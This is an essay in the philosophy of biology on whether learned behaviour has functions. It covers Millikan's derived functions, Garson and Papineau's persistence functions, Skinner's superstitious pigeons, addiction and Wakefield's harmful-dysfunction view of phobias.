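Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, restates the objection as a test of consistency. Suppose someone says that the chameleon's mechanism has the function of camouflage, and that such mechanisms have Normally performed it by producing patterns that match the background, but denies that the present pattern has a function. This sounds wrong, but Capraru finds no contradiction in it. If there is none, derived functions do not follow from direct ones, and Millikan has used one name for two different notions.

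Capraru considers a reply on Millikan's behalf that the function may belong to the match between skin and background, not to the skin pattern alone, since such matches have occurred many times before. Capraru's counterexample is a pen. It matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory, and a stranger may use it decades later on another continent.

Millikan replied to Preston in 1999 that the terms "adapted" and "derived" add nothing to her definition of proper function. They are a convenient way to talk about relational functions at work in particular circumstances, and all proper functions depend on a history of selection. Roloff develops this reply against Capraru. A pen's function is always the same, so it is not relational, and a theory can recognise both relational and non-relational functions without becoming two theories. Direct and derived functions are united because both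 depend on the same history of selection. For example, the history that gave the pigment mechanism its function also explains, together with the background, why the present colour is for hiding the animal.

Roloff's reply about pens works best for pens copied from earlier ones, but the first pen had no predecessors. Millikan would say that its function derived from its maker's purpose, and that such purposes have derived functions themselves. But that answer relies on the kind of function that Capraru questions.

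Capraru seems to be right that the definition has separate conditions for copies and for products. Millikan admitted in 1989 that functions might have turned out to be more than one kind of thing, as jade turned out to be two compounds. But she claimed that one phenomenon in fact underlies the various cases, so a definition with two conditions does not refute her.

Her treatment of the bee's dance suggests a stronger answer. She gives dances a general function of their own because earlier dances of the species guided workers to nectar. Roloff notes that each dance therefore belongs to a family with a direct function, even though the dances need not be copies of one another. We can treat the chameleon's colours the same way. Earlier colours that such mechanisms produced hid earlier chameleons, and the present brown belongs to that family. If so, it is harder for Capraru's speaker to deny that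 the present colour has a function, because the history that gives the mechanism its function also gives one to this family of colours.

The same reasoning applies to the otter. Pups in earlier generations acquired feeding habits from their mothers, and those habits nourished them. So the present habit has predecessors of its own type, even if no earlier pup ate urchins. This assumes that habits can be of one type because of how animals acquire them, even when they lead to quite different behaviour. Someone who thinks that eating urchins and eating abalone are simply different types of behaviour will still see two notions of function.

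### Products that come out wrong

The most doubtful part of Roloff's definition is the phrase "approximates, to some undefined degree", which comes from Millikan's 1984 book. But neither Roloff nor Millikan could simply delete it, because then only products of an entirely Normal process would have functions. If a chameleon with faulty pigment cells turned yellow on a green leaf, we would want to say that its skin was failing at its function of hiding the animal, but under the stricter definition the yellow skin would have no function.

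A strict condition would have worse consequences for beliefs. In Millikan's theory, the mechanisms that form beliefs have the relational function of producing true ones. Roloff points out that if these mechanisms always worked completely Normally, all beliefs would be true. Under a strict condition, false beliefs would therefore have no derived functions and so no content, and teleosemantics could no longer explain error. Roloff also relies on the looser wording to argue that habits learned through the effects of drugs can have derived functions.

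How loose the condition can be is harder to say. Imagine three more otter pups:

- A pup loses its mother, follows an unrelated female and learns to eat what she eats.
- A pup's mother eats urchins, but an infection has slightly damaged its learning mechanism, and it acquires a habit of eating starfish.
- A blow to the head damages the same part of a pup's brain and leaves it chewing kelp (seaweed).

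The habit of the pup that lost its mother surely has a function, since its brain worked normally and only its surroundings were unusual. The kelp-chewing surely has none, because nothing like learning took place. The starfish habit lies somewhere between, and because the required degree of approximation is undefined, we cannot use it to decide where to draw the line.

Wrongly counting the kelp-chewing as a product of learning might seem to do little damage, because Millikan says that a malformed product has the functions that its producer and the circumstances give it. The chameleon's yellow skin is for hiding it on a green leaf. By the same rule, the pup's starfish habit is for getting it to eat urchins, since that is what its mother eats. The mistake would therefore not imply that the pup is supposed to chew kelp, only that chewing kelp is another failure to eat urchins.

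But the bee's dance shows that malformed products can also acquire functions that suit their faulty form. Suppose that the nectar lies to the east and a bee mistakenly performs a dance for south. Her dance should send the workers east because the nectar is there, but it should also send them south because it has the form of a dance for south. Roloff mentions that Millikan's theory can account for conflicts between functions, and this appears to be one. If learned habits form a family as dances do, the starfish habit also has two functions, one of which is to get the pup to eat starfish. The strongest reply to Capraru therefore makes the loose condition harder to accept, because anything that counts as a learned habit may then have the function of producing whatever behaviour it produces.

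Vagueness alone would not trouble Millikan. She recommends describing the clear cases, exploring how they shade into unclear ones and then stopping, because nature seldom has clean divisions. No exact point separates a deformed heart from a mere lump of tissue, for example. But we can usually examine a deformed heart's position and blood vessels and compare it with thousands of healthy hearts. A learned habit may be the only one of its kind, which leaves us little evidence except how the animal acquired it.

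One way to tighten the condition is to require that the mechanism itself work Normally, so that only the surroundings may be unusual. This would keep the habit of the pup that followed a stranger and exclude the kelp-chewing. It would also exclude the starfish habit and the yellow skin, because in both cases the mechanism is faulty. Millikan could not accept this change, because she wants such products to count as malformed, not as things without a function. She would instead need to say which resemblances to the Normal process count. For learned behaviour, that depends on how the particular learning mechanism works, which the general definition does not specify.

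## Whether learning is itself a selection process that creates functions

On Millikan's account, a learned habit gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and that mechanism got its function from natural selection. A rival account holds that learning itself creates the habit's function, because trial and error keeps what succeeds, much as natural selection does. If pumping is the heart's function because it explains why there are hearts, then getting food may be the function of a learned trick because it explains why the animal still performs the trick.

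### From Skinner to Papineau

In his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences", B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to develop the study of operant conditioning, claimed that natural selection, operant conditioning and the evolution of cultures all work in the same way. He argued that in each case the past consequences of something explain why it is common now. Skinner hoped to do without talk of purposes, whereas philosophers who made the same comparison wanted to explain them.

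One of them was David Papineau, whose formula from a 1987 book Kingsbury quotes in *Learning and Selection* (2008). Under this formula, a characteristic is there in order to produce an effect if it is there now because some past selection process favoured it for producing that effect. The formula does not mention genes or ancestors, so a process within one lifetime could satisfy it. Millikan too suggested, in 1984, that behaviours undergo a kind of reproduction that gives them new functions, as Garson and Papineau (2019) point out in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*.

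Papineau's example of human learning is a child who says "blue" when pointing at blue things. Other people respond with encouragement, so the tendency to form the belief that leads to saying "blue" becomes fixed, and tendencies that lead to the wrong word die out. Kingsbury objects that the encouragement comes too late to explain what the child believes about colours. Four-month-old infants can already tell colours apart, long before anyone could reward them for getting a colour right. At most, the encouragement selects a belief about the *word* "blue". Even that is doubtful, because children learn words without such feedback, a point Kingsbury takes from Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on Skinner's theory of language.

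### Selecting and sorting

Other kinds of learning might still be selection, depending on what selection is. Kingsbury starts from a definition by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, who in 2001 proposed a single account of selection for evolution, the immune system and operant conditioning. Their definition requires items that vary, interact with their environment and replicate, or make copies of themselves. The variation must also cause some items to do better in the environment than others and so leave more copies, and the cycle repeats. In the immune system, for example, different cells produce different antibodies, and when a virus arrives, the cells whose antibodies fit it multiply.

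Copying is the hardest of these requirements to find in learning. Kingsbury relaxes it a little, because "replication" usually implies great accuracy and natural selection needs only some inheritance between generations. She then proposes three conditions that any copy or descendant must meet:

1. it shares some properties with the original;
2. the original is a cause of its existence;
3. it would have lacked some of those shared properties if the original had lacked them.

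Something can meet all three conditions without being a copy. If last week's meal gave someone the energy to get this week's, the two meals may meet the conditions, but this week's meal is not a descendant of last week's.

Kingsbury insists that selection requires copying because, without that requirement, we would have to accept that the hardness of rocks on a beach has a function. Waves grind the soft rocks into sand first, and eventually only the hard ones remain. The rocks vary, and the variation affects how long they last, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* withstanding the waves. Kingsbury calls this process sorting rather than selection. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and hard rocks had more offspring because they lasted longer, today's rocks would be hard because of what hardness did for their ancestors, and so their hardness would have a function.

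### A pigeon, a gardener and a reader

A pigeon is in a box with several objects, including a button that releases food when pecked. At first the pigeon scratches the floor, pecks here and there, and hits the button only by accident. Gradually it pecks the button more and does other things less. Pieces of behaviour vary, the box responds to them differently, and the ones that bring food multiply. Kingsbury agrees that operant conditioning seems to meet the definition, provided that one peck can be a copy of an earlier one.

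Her next example is a gardener who takes five years to learn to grow good tomatoes. The gardener first plants varieties A and B in untreated soil. A does better, but not well enough, so the gardener gives up on B and tries A in more acidic and less acidic soil. The plants in the more acidic soil improve. The next year the gardener also adds nutrients, and the tomatoes are good from then on. Each trial tests a hypothesis, and the last hypothesis becomes a belief.

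We can draw a family tree of these hypotheses, in which the successful ones have modified descendants and the failures have none. But the winning hypothesis has no descendants either, because the gardener stops modifying it. It survives its final tests without reproducing, and the definition counts only reproduction as success.

Kingsbury therefore considers whether the items that multiply could instead be the acts of planting, or the occasions when the gardener recalls the hypothesis. Both continue after the rival hypotheses have gone. However, this spring's planting doesn't seem to be a copy of last spring's. The two plantings come from a lasting state in the gardener's head, much as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow and neither descends from the other. The pigeon's pecks presumably come from a lasting state too. Kingsbury does not find this decisive, because hearts are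 the standard example of things that form a lineage, yet a mother's heart does not directly cause her daughter's. She concludes that trial and error may sometimes be selection.

The comparison with hearts is weaker than it seems. The two hearts come from genes, and the daughter's genes are copies of her mother's, whereas the two plantings come from a single state that persists from one year to the next. In this respect the plantings are more like the blood cells. One hypothesis seems to last in the gardener's head while others disappear, which on Kingsbury's view is only sorting.

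Finally, someone reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France and comes to believe it. She forgets some of what she saw, such as the typeface and the colour of the print. But she does not discard rival beliefs, such as "Paris is the capital of Spain", because readers often never consider any. The belief need not bring her any reward either. People may naturally enjoy acquiring information, but that pleasure could not favour one belief over its rivals if there were none. Kingsbury concludes that learning from testimony is definitely not selection. People get many of their beliefs this way, so the selection account cannot be a general explanation of how learned beliefs have functions.

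### Why concepts don't rescue the account

A defender of the account could appeal to the concepts that make up a belief. The reader's belief about Paris is new, but she acquired the concept of a city long ago. If some selection process gave her concepts their functions, the belief might have a function because its parts do.

Kingsbury doubts that concept learning is selection. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini describes it that way because he thinks that infants start with many inborn dispositions and that experience determines which ones develop. Some of these dispositions survive and others disappear, but none multiply, so this too looks like sorting.

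Her main argument is that functions do not combine as meanings do. Suppose a handle, a cog and a blade from various old devices come together by accident. The handle is for turning the cog, the cog for turning the blade, and the blade for cutting the lid of a can. The whole thing will open cans if each part does its job, but it is not *for* anything. Similarly, a belief does not get a function just because its concepts have functions, even though the meaning of "snow is white" depends on the meanings of its words.

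One might reply that beliefs do not come together by accident, because something in the mind assembles them and presumably evolved to do so. But this reply amounts to Millikan's account, since the belief then gets its function from the mechanism that assembled it. Kingsbury also mentions that learned beliefs might have content without having functions, because they consist of concepts that have content.

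### Doing without copies

Garson and Papineau concede that nothing worth calling reproduction obviously happens when a brain learns. They consider whether synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to another, might reproduce. An early synapse might bring its neuron nourishment that allows it to form more synapses. The early synapse would then be a cause of the later ones, but they don't think it would be their parent. Similarly, a woman's first child may bring her so much joy that she has another, but that doesn't make the first child a parent of the second.

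They reply to Kingsbury that functions do not require copying. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, had already defined a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer either to reproduce more or to last longer than others in a population. Functions that depend on lasting longer are called persistence functions. Garson argues that selected-effects theory is attractive because it explains why a trait exists, separates its function from its by-products and allows for malfunction. A history of outlasting rivals can also provide these three benefits, so he considers it arbitrary to require offspring.

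Garson and Papineau use a deliberately simple example. A rat enters an unfamiliar place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons tends to fire in response to red things and another in response to blue things. Both have synapses with a third neuron that makes the rat feed.

1. The rat approaches a red thing. The "red" neuron activates the third neuron, and the rat eats and gets food.
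2. The rat approaches a blue thing. The "blue" neuron activates the third neuron, and the rat tries to eat but gets nothing.
3. As a result, the red neuron's synapse stays and the blue neuron's synapse disappears.

Garson and Papineau say that the surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, since that is why it outlasted the other. But both synapses made the rat try to eat, and only the survivor did so when food was available, so its function must be to cause feeding in certain circumstances. Garson and Papineau allow for functions of this kind, but leave open whether the synapse represents red things or edible things, which depends on one's theory of content.

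No earlier rat need have had a synapse with this function. The synapse also uses energy, but that is a by-product. If someone replaces the red food with red plastic, the rat goes hungry because its surroundings have changed, not because the synapse has malfunctioned. The synapse would malfunction if damage stopped it from passing signals. The example uses single synapses for simplicity, but a long pathway or a group of synapses could acquire a function in the same way.

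### Dopamine and the survival of synapses

To show that real brains might work like this, Garson and Papineau draw on research into dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would vigorously stimulate certain parts of their own brains with electricity. Later experiments traced the effect to neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. According to a hypothesis that Garson and Papineau describe as widely accepted, these neurons respond to *unexpected* rewards, not to rewards as such, so a burst of dopamine occurs when things have gone better than expected.

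It is less clear how such a burst changes behaviour. One plausible idea is that the dopamine reaches many synapses between the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and a deeper structure called the nucleus accumbens, but strengthens only those that were involved in the rewarded behaviour. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues describe dopamine as influencing a competition, which is the kind of description the selection account depends on.

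This research supports the claim that reward strengthens some synapses more than others, but it is weaker evidence for the rat example, in which one synapse vanishes. Garson and Papineau give a clear case of vanishing synapses, but it comes from early development. In newborn rats, several neurons connect with each muscle fibre, and within weeks only one still does. A synapse that has only grown weaker than its neighbour still exists, so strictly speaking its neighbour has not outlasted it. Garson and Papineau could say that what persists is a strong connection, whether or not the weaker synapse disappears, but then the surviving item is no longer simply a synapse.

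### Keeping out the rocks

If lasting longer is enough to give something a function, the hard rocks on Kingsbury's beach appear to have one. Pierrick Bourrat has suggested accepting this and treating the rocks as an uninteresting case. Garson wants to exclude them because he is trying to define the functions biologists attribute to hearts and wings, and biologists do not think a crumbling rock is malfunctioning.

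Garson and Papineau offered two ways to exclude the rocks. One is to require *cumulative* selection, in which later rounds build on the results of earlier ones, as in the evolution of the eye. Neurons may meet this requirement. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre that outcompetes others for a site in the brain can send out new branches and form further connections, and so might compete again. But the requirement may exclude too much. Many people would say that the dark wings of peppered moths are for camouflage, yet dark moths became common around Manchester in the nineteenth century through what looks like a single, simple change.

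So Garson and Papineau relied mainly on another requirement, that the items belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Scattered rocks don't meet it, because how fast one wears away doesn't affect the rest.

Critics responded by imagining rocks that do affect one another. Neander suggested a pile in which the rocks rub together whenever a wave comes in, so that the hard ones help to wear down the soft. Garson answered that a population must also have a high degree of linkage, a measure he took from the philosopher John Matthewson:

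linkage = actual number of interactions that affect members' chances ÷ possible number of such interactions

Ten rocks in a row, each affecting only its neighbours, have a linkage of 0.2, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs interact. But three rocks that all rub against each other have a linkage of 1, the highest possible value, as Roloff (2023) points out in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*. Brandon Conley described a larger group with high linkage, in which a machine shakes a container of rocks until they wear one another away. Peter Schulte used a rockfall to make the same point.

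Schulte concluded that the members of a population must compete. On his definition, one individual competes with another if it harms the other's chances by doing something that improves its own. A mouse competes with another when it gets to a food pellet first, but a hard rock that grinds down a soft one does not compete with it, because the collision also wears away the hard rock.

In 2024, Garson admitted that his earlier criteria had not excluded the rocks, and built on Schulte's idea. He thinks Schulte's definition covers too much. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it may harm the others that drink there, but it is not competing with them. Under Garson's new definition, the members of a population must be of the same type, and their use of a common resource must affect each other's ability to use it. They may help each other as well as compete, as when animals defend a pool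 together. Rocks in a shaker do not use anything that other rocks need, so they do not form a population.

This excludes the rocks, but it may exclude the rat's synapses too. The blue neuron's synapse may have disappeared because the other synapse took something both needed, such as space on the third neuron. Alternatively, the rat's brain may keep any synapse that leads to reward and remove any that does not, regardless of what happens to the others. Then the two synapses, like two scattered rocks, would not form a population, and the survivor would have no persistence function. The rat would have learned the same thing either way, so it is hard to believe that the learned habit has a function in one case and not in the other.

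### Which competitors count

Roloff argues that the population requirement also has trouble excluding irrelevant competitors. In Garson's own example, an octopus has a neuron that responds to crabs and connects to two others, one that causes attack and one that causes retreat. When the octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, the pain inhibits the attack connection, and from then on the octopus will probably retreat. This explanation compares only the two connections, but their survival also depends on other parts of the brain and on whether the octopus survives among rival octopuses with neurons of their own.

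If all these neurons belong to the population, some outlast the connection for retreat and others don't, and the comparison no longer explains why that connection survived. Roloff considers drawing the boundary where interactions become much less frequent, but doubts that this would pick out the two connections, because what happens to them depends on what happens to the whole animal.

Garson's 2024 definition partly answers this objection. Nutrients, for example, are not of the same type as synapses, so they aren't members of the population. But the octopus has many other synapses of the same type, which presumably need the same supplies. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* also criticizes the phrase "of the same type". The phrase should exclude competition between different species, but the paper argues that this restriction fails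 because it is arbitrary on one interpretation.

Conley would rather return to copying and use Millikan's derived functions for the products of learning. Garson replies that the traditional theory has similar trouble with lifeless things. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into its gaps, with smooth bearings more likely to fall in than rough ones. We would not want to say that the crystals or the smoothness of the bearings have functions. Garson hopes that the population requirement will exclude such cases from both theories, but his new definition may not exclude them, since crystals that grow in the same water use up the same dissolved minerals.

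### What persistence explains

Roloff thinks persistence functions will be marginal even if someone finds a good definition of a population. Without copying, a useful item can outlast its rivals but cannot spread, so the population can only shrink. A surviving synapse also keeps nearly all its properties together. Its history explains why that synapse still exists, whereas the history of hearts explains why a certain kind of heart became common.

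This difference is real, but it may not matter much for learning. When we ask why a rat still approaches red things, we are asking about one rat, and the survival of something in its brain may be the explanation we want. The difference does weaken Garson's complaint that Millikan added a separate notion of function to her basic theory, because his own definition allows either reproduction or persistence, and if Roloff is right, these explain different things.

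Harriet Fagerberg rejects Garson's theory for another reason: it can impose conflicting standards on a single trait. Garson illustrates the problem with an antibody whose evolved function is to attack foreign particles, but which selection within the body has favoured for attacking healthy tissue. He accepts that such conflicts can occur and finds them interesting. He adds that the traditional theory also permits them, because natural selection can act on both individuals and groups. Among the insects called water striders, for example, selection between individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection between groups opposes it.

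The possibility of conflict means that we must sometimes specify which history we have in mind before we can say whether a learned behaviour is a case of proper functioning, but it is not a reason to prefer the traditional theory.

### Which learning each account covers

The two accounts usually agree about what a learned item is for. Garson and Papineau grant that all the familiar mechanisms of selection within a lifetime, including operant conditioning, evolved to produce useful traits, so the products of these mechanisms have derived functions too. They think drug addiction may be an exception. The accounts differ more in which kinds of learning they cover.

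Garson and Papineau do not apply their account to classical conditioning, in which neurons that fire together become connected whether or not the connection has any useful effect, so they say that the connection has a derived function. An aversion to a food that made an animal ill should be treated the same way, if it results from classical conditioning. The aversion does not arise from past benefits of avoiding the food, which the animal may never have avoided before. So the selection account does not explain the function of one of the simplest examples of learned behaviour.

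The view that learning is a selection process may do better with concepts than Kingsbury expected. In a 2017 book, Millikan suggested that people have mental "trackers" for recognising things again, and that they keep, change or discard a tracker depending on whether it leads them to contradict themselves. Garson and Papineau imagine a man with one tracker for both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. He eats cotton candy and judges that the stuff is sweet, then tries fibreglass and judges that it is not. He must give up the tracker, refine it or split it in two. This kind of selection does not depend on rewards from other people. But because the trackers persist without multiplying, it creates functions only if persistence is enough to create them.

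Imitation, by contrast, involves copying. The learner's behaviour resembles the model's, exists because of it and would have been different if the model had behaved differently. A single act of imitation involves no selection, but if animals copy successful behaviour more often than unsuccessful behaviour, the copied behaviour can acquire a function as it spreads, as Millikan's original definition allows for customs.

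The table assumes, for derived functions, that natural selection favoured the learning mechanism for producing results of the relevant kind.

| Kind of learning | Selection with copying | Selection by persistence | Derived functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operant conditioning | yes, if one performance can be a copy of another | yes, if the rivals form a population | yes |
| Testing hypotheses | sometimes, if there is a lineage of hypotheses, acts or thoughts | yes, if the rivals form a population | yes |
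| Classical conditioning | no | no | yes |
| Forming concepts | doubtful | possibly, if people discard concepts that lead to contradictions | yes |
| Imitation | yes, if learners copy successful behaviour more often | only if the learner tries out alternatives and drops some | yes |
| Testimony | no | no, unless the learner already had rival beliefs in mind | yes |

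## When learning works normally and the result is harmful or useless

A healthy animal can learn something that does it no good. Hungry pigeons perform rituals that have no effect on when food arrives, people become addicted to drugs, and a single dog bite can leave someone terrified of dogs for life. It is hard to say whether these are cases of proper functioning, partly because "is it functioning properly?" runs four questions together:

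- Is the learning mechanism intact, or is something in it broken?
- Did the mechanism work in Normal conditions, meaning those in which such mechanisms helped the animal's ancestors?
- Does the learned behaviour do what it is for?
- Is the result good for the animal?

When a rat avoids a food that really did poison it, the answer to all four questions is yes. Suppose instead that an infection made the rat ill and the food was harmless. The learning mechanism is just as healthy, but the conditions were not Normal, because avoiding a food helped ancestral rats only when that food had made them ill. Avoiding the food doesn't protect this rat and may make it miss meals. A broken mechanism can also have a good result. A rat with a damaged brain might take a dislike to some food for no reason, and the food might happen to be poisonous.

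### Pigeons fed by a clock

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes an experiment on eight pigeons. Skinner kept each bird hungry, at 75 percent of its well-fed weight, and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the hopper began to appear regularly.

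Skinner argued that a bird happens to be doing something when the food appears and so tends to do it again. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird is likely to be doing the same thing, which strengthens the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. The habits could be very persistent. One bird, which received food once a minute, came to hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the feedings, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit almost disappeared. He compared the birds to card players who perform rituals to change their luck.

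If Skinner was right, the pigeons' learning mechanism was intact, since it made them repeat whatever they had been doing just before food arrived. But the conditions were not Normal. Repeating such behaviour presumably helped ancestral pigeons when the behaviour had produced the food, as scratching among leaves turns up seeds, whereas Skinner's clock delivered food regardless of what the birds did.

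Whether the rituals did what they were for depends on where learned behaviour gets its function. Head-tossing never brought the pigeon food, so bringing food cannot explain why the habit persisted when others did not. The habit therefore has no persistence function of getting food, and cannot fail to perform such a function. If its function instead comes from the learning mechanism, which evolved to make pigeons repeat behaviour that gets food, then head-tossing is for getting food and always fails. Millikan's discussion of the rat that ate soap supports this second answer, because she thinks the rat should avoid soap even if something else made it ill.

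The second answer also explains why the ritual seems futile, since a behaviour can be futile only if it has some aim. A defender of persistence functions could reply that the aim is the bird's own. The bird wants food and isn't getting it by tossing its head, whether or not the habit has a function. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the bird wants, which teleosemantics would have to explain through some other function.

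#### A closer look at the birds

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what four pigeons did in each second between feedings. The pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behaviour.

Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. These *interim activities* differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a *terminal response*, which usually continued until the food came. All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that contained the food opening.

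It is hard to reconcile Skinner's explanation with how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else. Food therefore followed this behaviour most often, and by Skinner's explanation it should have grown stronger. Instead it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in the earlier ones. No bird that had begun to peck switched to another terminal response.

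Staddon and Simmelhag thought an alternative explanation described most of their results. Pigeons peck at food, so the birds may have come to peck when food was due, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal. But they thought this could not be the whole explanation. For example, it doesn't explain why the birds aimed their pecks at the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that an animal's situation prompts behaviours suited to that situation, before any reward, and that reward then eliminates some of these and leaves others. They compared the process to natural selection, as defenders of persistence functions later did.

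Skinner stood by his description of the birds, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he was "quite sure" of the original observation and had often repeated it in lectures (quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). But Staddon and Simmelhag mainly disputed his explanation of the behaviour. They suspected that some of his birds' rituals were interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training. They accepted that the hopping was a terminal response, because the bird hopped faster as the next feeding approached.

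This reinterpretation changes which functions we should attribute to the behaviour, though it doesn't suggest that the learning mechanism was broken. A mechanism that gets a pigeon pecking when and where food is due would normally help it eat. The pecking in the cage therefore plausibly has the derived function of getting food, and fails because there is nothing on the wall to eat. The circling and flapping may have no function connected with food. Staddon and Simmelhag likened them to the excessive drinking of rats that receive food at intervals, which is also hard to explain by reward.

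The habits did the birds little harm. As Skinner noted, the food would have come just as often if the pigeon had done nothing. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams reported a variation with a worse result. They lit a disc for a few seconds before each feeding, and pigeons began to peck it. The pigeons kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food.

### A signal of reward without the reward

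Skinner's pigeons received a real reward that their behaviour had not caused, whereas taking an addictive drug produces the burst of dopamine that normally follows an unexpected reward, without the reward itself. Garson and Papineau point out that alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and several other drugs release large amounts of dopamine whether or not anything biologically rewarding has happened. The brain then strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking the drug.

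Garson and Papineau regard this short circuit as a selection mechanism in its own right, a "rogue" one that arose as an accidental by-product of the mechanism that evolved. It preserves the connections that lead to dopamine, so a habit of seeking cocaine has the persistence function of getting cocaine. They say it also operates in ordinary learning, where nobody notices it because dopamine and reward occur together.

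They deny that getting cocaine is a derived function of the habit. Operant conditioning evolved to produce behaviour that has led to biologically rewarding outcomes in the individual's experience, and seeking cocaine has not led to any. The example matters to their case because most products of learning have both a derived function and a persistence function. If the cocaine habit has only a persistence function, learning can create functions that evolution did not supply.

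Roloff replies that the cocaine habit does have a derived function, because the process behind it is close enough to the Normal one. A short explanation of what happens in the drug user's brain begins with the dopamine and describes how it strengthens a connection. At this level, everything happens as it did in our ancestors. A fuller explanation includes where the dopamine came from, and here the drug user differs from them. The conditions are therefore not Normal, but nothing is broken, which Roloff compares to a coffee machine that has no coffee in it but is not out of order.

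Roloff seems right that the mechanism is intact, at least when the habit begins. Years of heavy use may damage the brain, so the mechanism may not stay intact. Anyone who accepts Millikan's theory will also find it hard to deny that the habit has any derived functions, since the theory already allows false beliefs to have them.

But this doesn't show which function the habit has. If operant conditioning is for making animals repeat what brings food and other biological rewards, the cocaine habit inherits the function of bringing such rewards, and it fails to do so every time the user takes the drug. On Garson and Papineau's account, the habit performs its function each time. The habit could have both functions, so Roloff can be right that it has a derived function without showing that this is the one Garson and Papineau had in mind.

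Roloff could describe the mechanism's job more narrowly, as making animals repeat any behaviour followed by a burst of dopamine. Getting cocaine might then be a derived function after all. Millikan's rat gives this some support, because its rule is about foods followed by illness, and illness is only a sign of poison, just as dopamine is only a sign of reward. Garson and Papineau would object that dopamine is merely the means by which conditioning selects for rewards. But the evolutionary history includes both, since dopamine strengthened the right connections and those connections brought in food. It is not clear that this history makes one the function and the other a mere means.

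So the drug case shows, at most, that learning can create a function that conflicts with an inherited one. It does not show that learning creates functions where evolution supplies none. Even the weaker claim depends on whether the competing connections form a population, the requirement Garson introduced to exclude hard rocks on a beach. Roloff leaves that question open and calls it the hardest part of the argument.

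### Fears that outlast the danger

Philosophers of psychiatry also disagree about how narrowly to describe what a mechanism is for. Suppose a large dog bites a boy, and he is terrified of dogs for the next thirty years. His fear is a learned phobia. Poulton and Menzies (2002) argue that some fears arise without any experience linking the feared thing with harm, but the problem here concerns phobias that do arise from such experience.

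#### Wakefield's definition of disorder

Jerome Wakefield holds that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept* (Fagerberg, 2023) explains that Wakefield's two criteria have not changed since 1992. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from an internal mechanism being unable to do what natural selection designed it to do. The second criterion prevents a society from calling people disordered merely because it disapproves of them. It also excludes normal but unpleasant states, such as nerves before a job interview.

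In 2000 Dominic Murphy and Robert Woolfolk objected that people can have disorders even when everything inside them is working as designed. Their examples included disorders acquired through normal learning. They could say that if the bitten boy's learning mechanism was intact, nothing in him has failed, yet he has a disorder.

Wakefield replied in *Spandrels, Vestigial Organs, and Such* (2000) that conditions produced by normal learning can involve a dysfunction, and that we consider them disorders only when they do. A process can work properly and still produce something defective. A key-cutting machine that accurately copies the wrong key is not broken, but the new key will never open the owner's door. Similarly, the boy's learning mechanism might work perfectly and leave him with a fear that cannot perform its function. LibreTexts' *Harmful Dysfunction*, a textbook account of Wakefield's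 view, describes one function of learning as making fear roughly as strong as the actual danger. A fear that stays at its maximum no matter how dangerous the dog is would not meet this standard.

#### The gosling and the porcupine

Wakefield applied the same reasoning to a gosling. Newly hatched goslings become attached to the first large object they see that moves in a suitable way, which is normally their mother. If a gosling sees a passing porcupine first, it follows the porcupine. Wakefield said that the gosling's disposition to follow the porcupine is a dysfunction.

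Garson disagrees in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*. He argues that the mechanism did what it evolved to do when it attached the gosling to the first suitable object. He thinks there would have been a dysfunction if the porcupine had come by at the right time, moving in the right way, and the gosling had *not* become attached to it.

This disagreement reflects a general problem about functions. The heart beats, which circulates blood, which carries nutrients to cells. Natural selection favoured hearts for all these effects. Suppose an artery bursts in someone's brain, so blood no longer circulates properly even though the heart beats steadily. If the heart's function is to circulate blood, we might have to call the heart dysfunctional, but a surgeon should repair the artery, not the heart. Garson therefore accepts Neander's proposal that an item malfunctions only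 when it cannot perform its most immediate function, which for the heart is beating.

This rule sensibly implies that the gosling's attachment-forming mechanism is sound, but Wakefield was talking about the attachment it formed. The attachment's function is to keep the gosling near its mother, which an attachment to a porcupine could not do in any surroundings. Garson could apply his rule again and say that the attachment's most immediate function is to make the gosling follow whatever it is attached to, which it does. But the attachment still fails at its further function of keeping the gosling near its mother, and whether that failure counts as a dysfunction depends on how strictly we apply the rule.

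If the boy's phobia would protect him were other dogs as dangerous as the one that bit him, the trouble lies in his surroundings, where most dogs are friendly. If he is so frightened that he freezes or runs into traffic, the fear would not protect him even among dangerous dogs, and the defect is in the fear itself. Wakefield could say that only the second kind of phobia is a disorder. But the first kind can also ruin a life, and many clinicians would presumably treat both.

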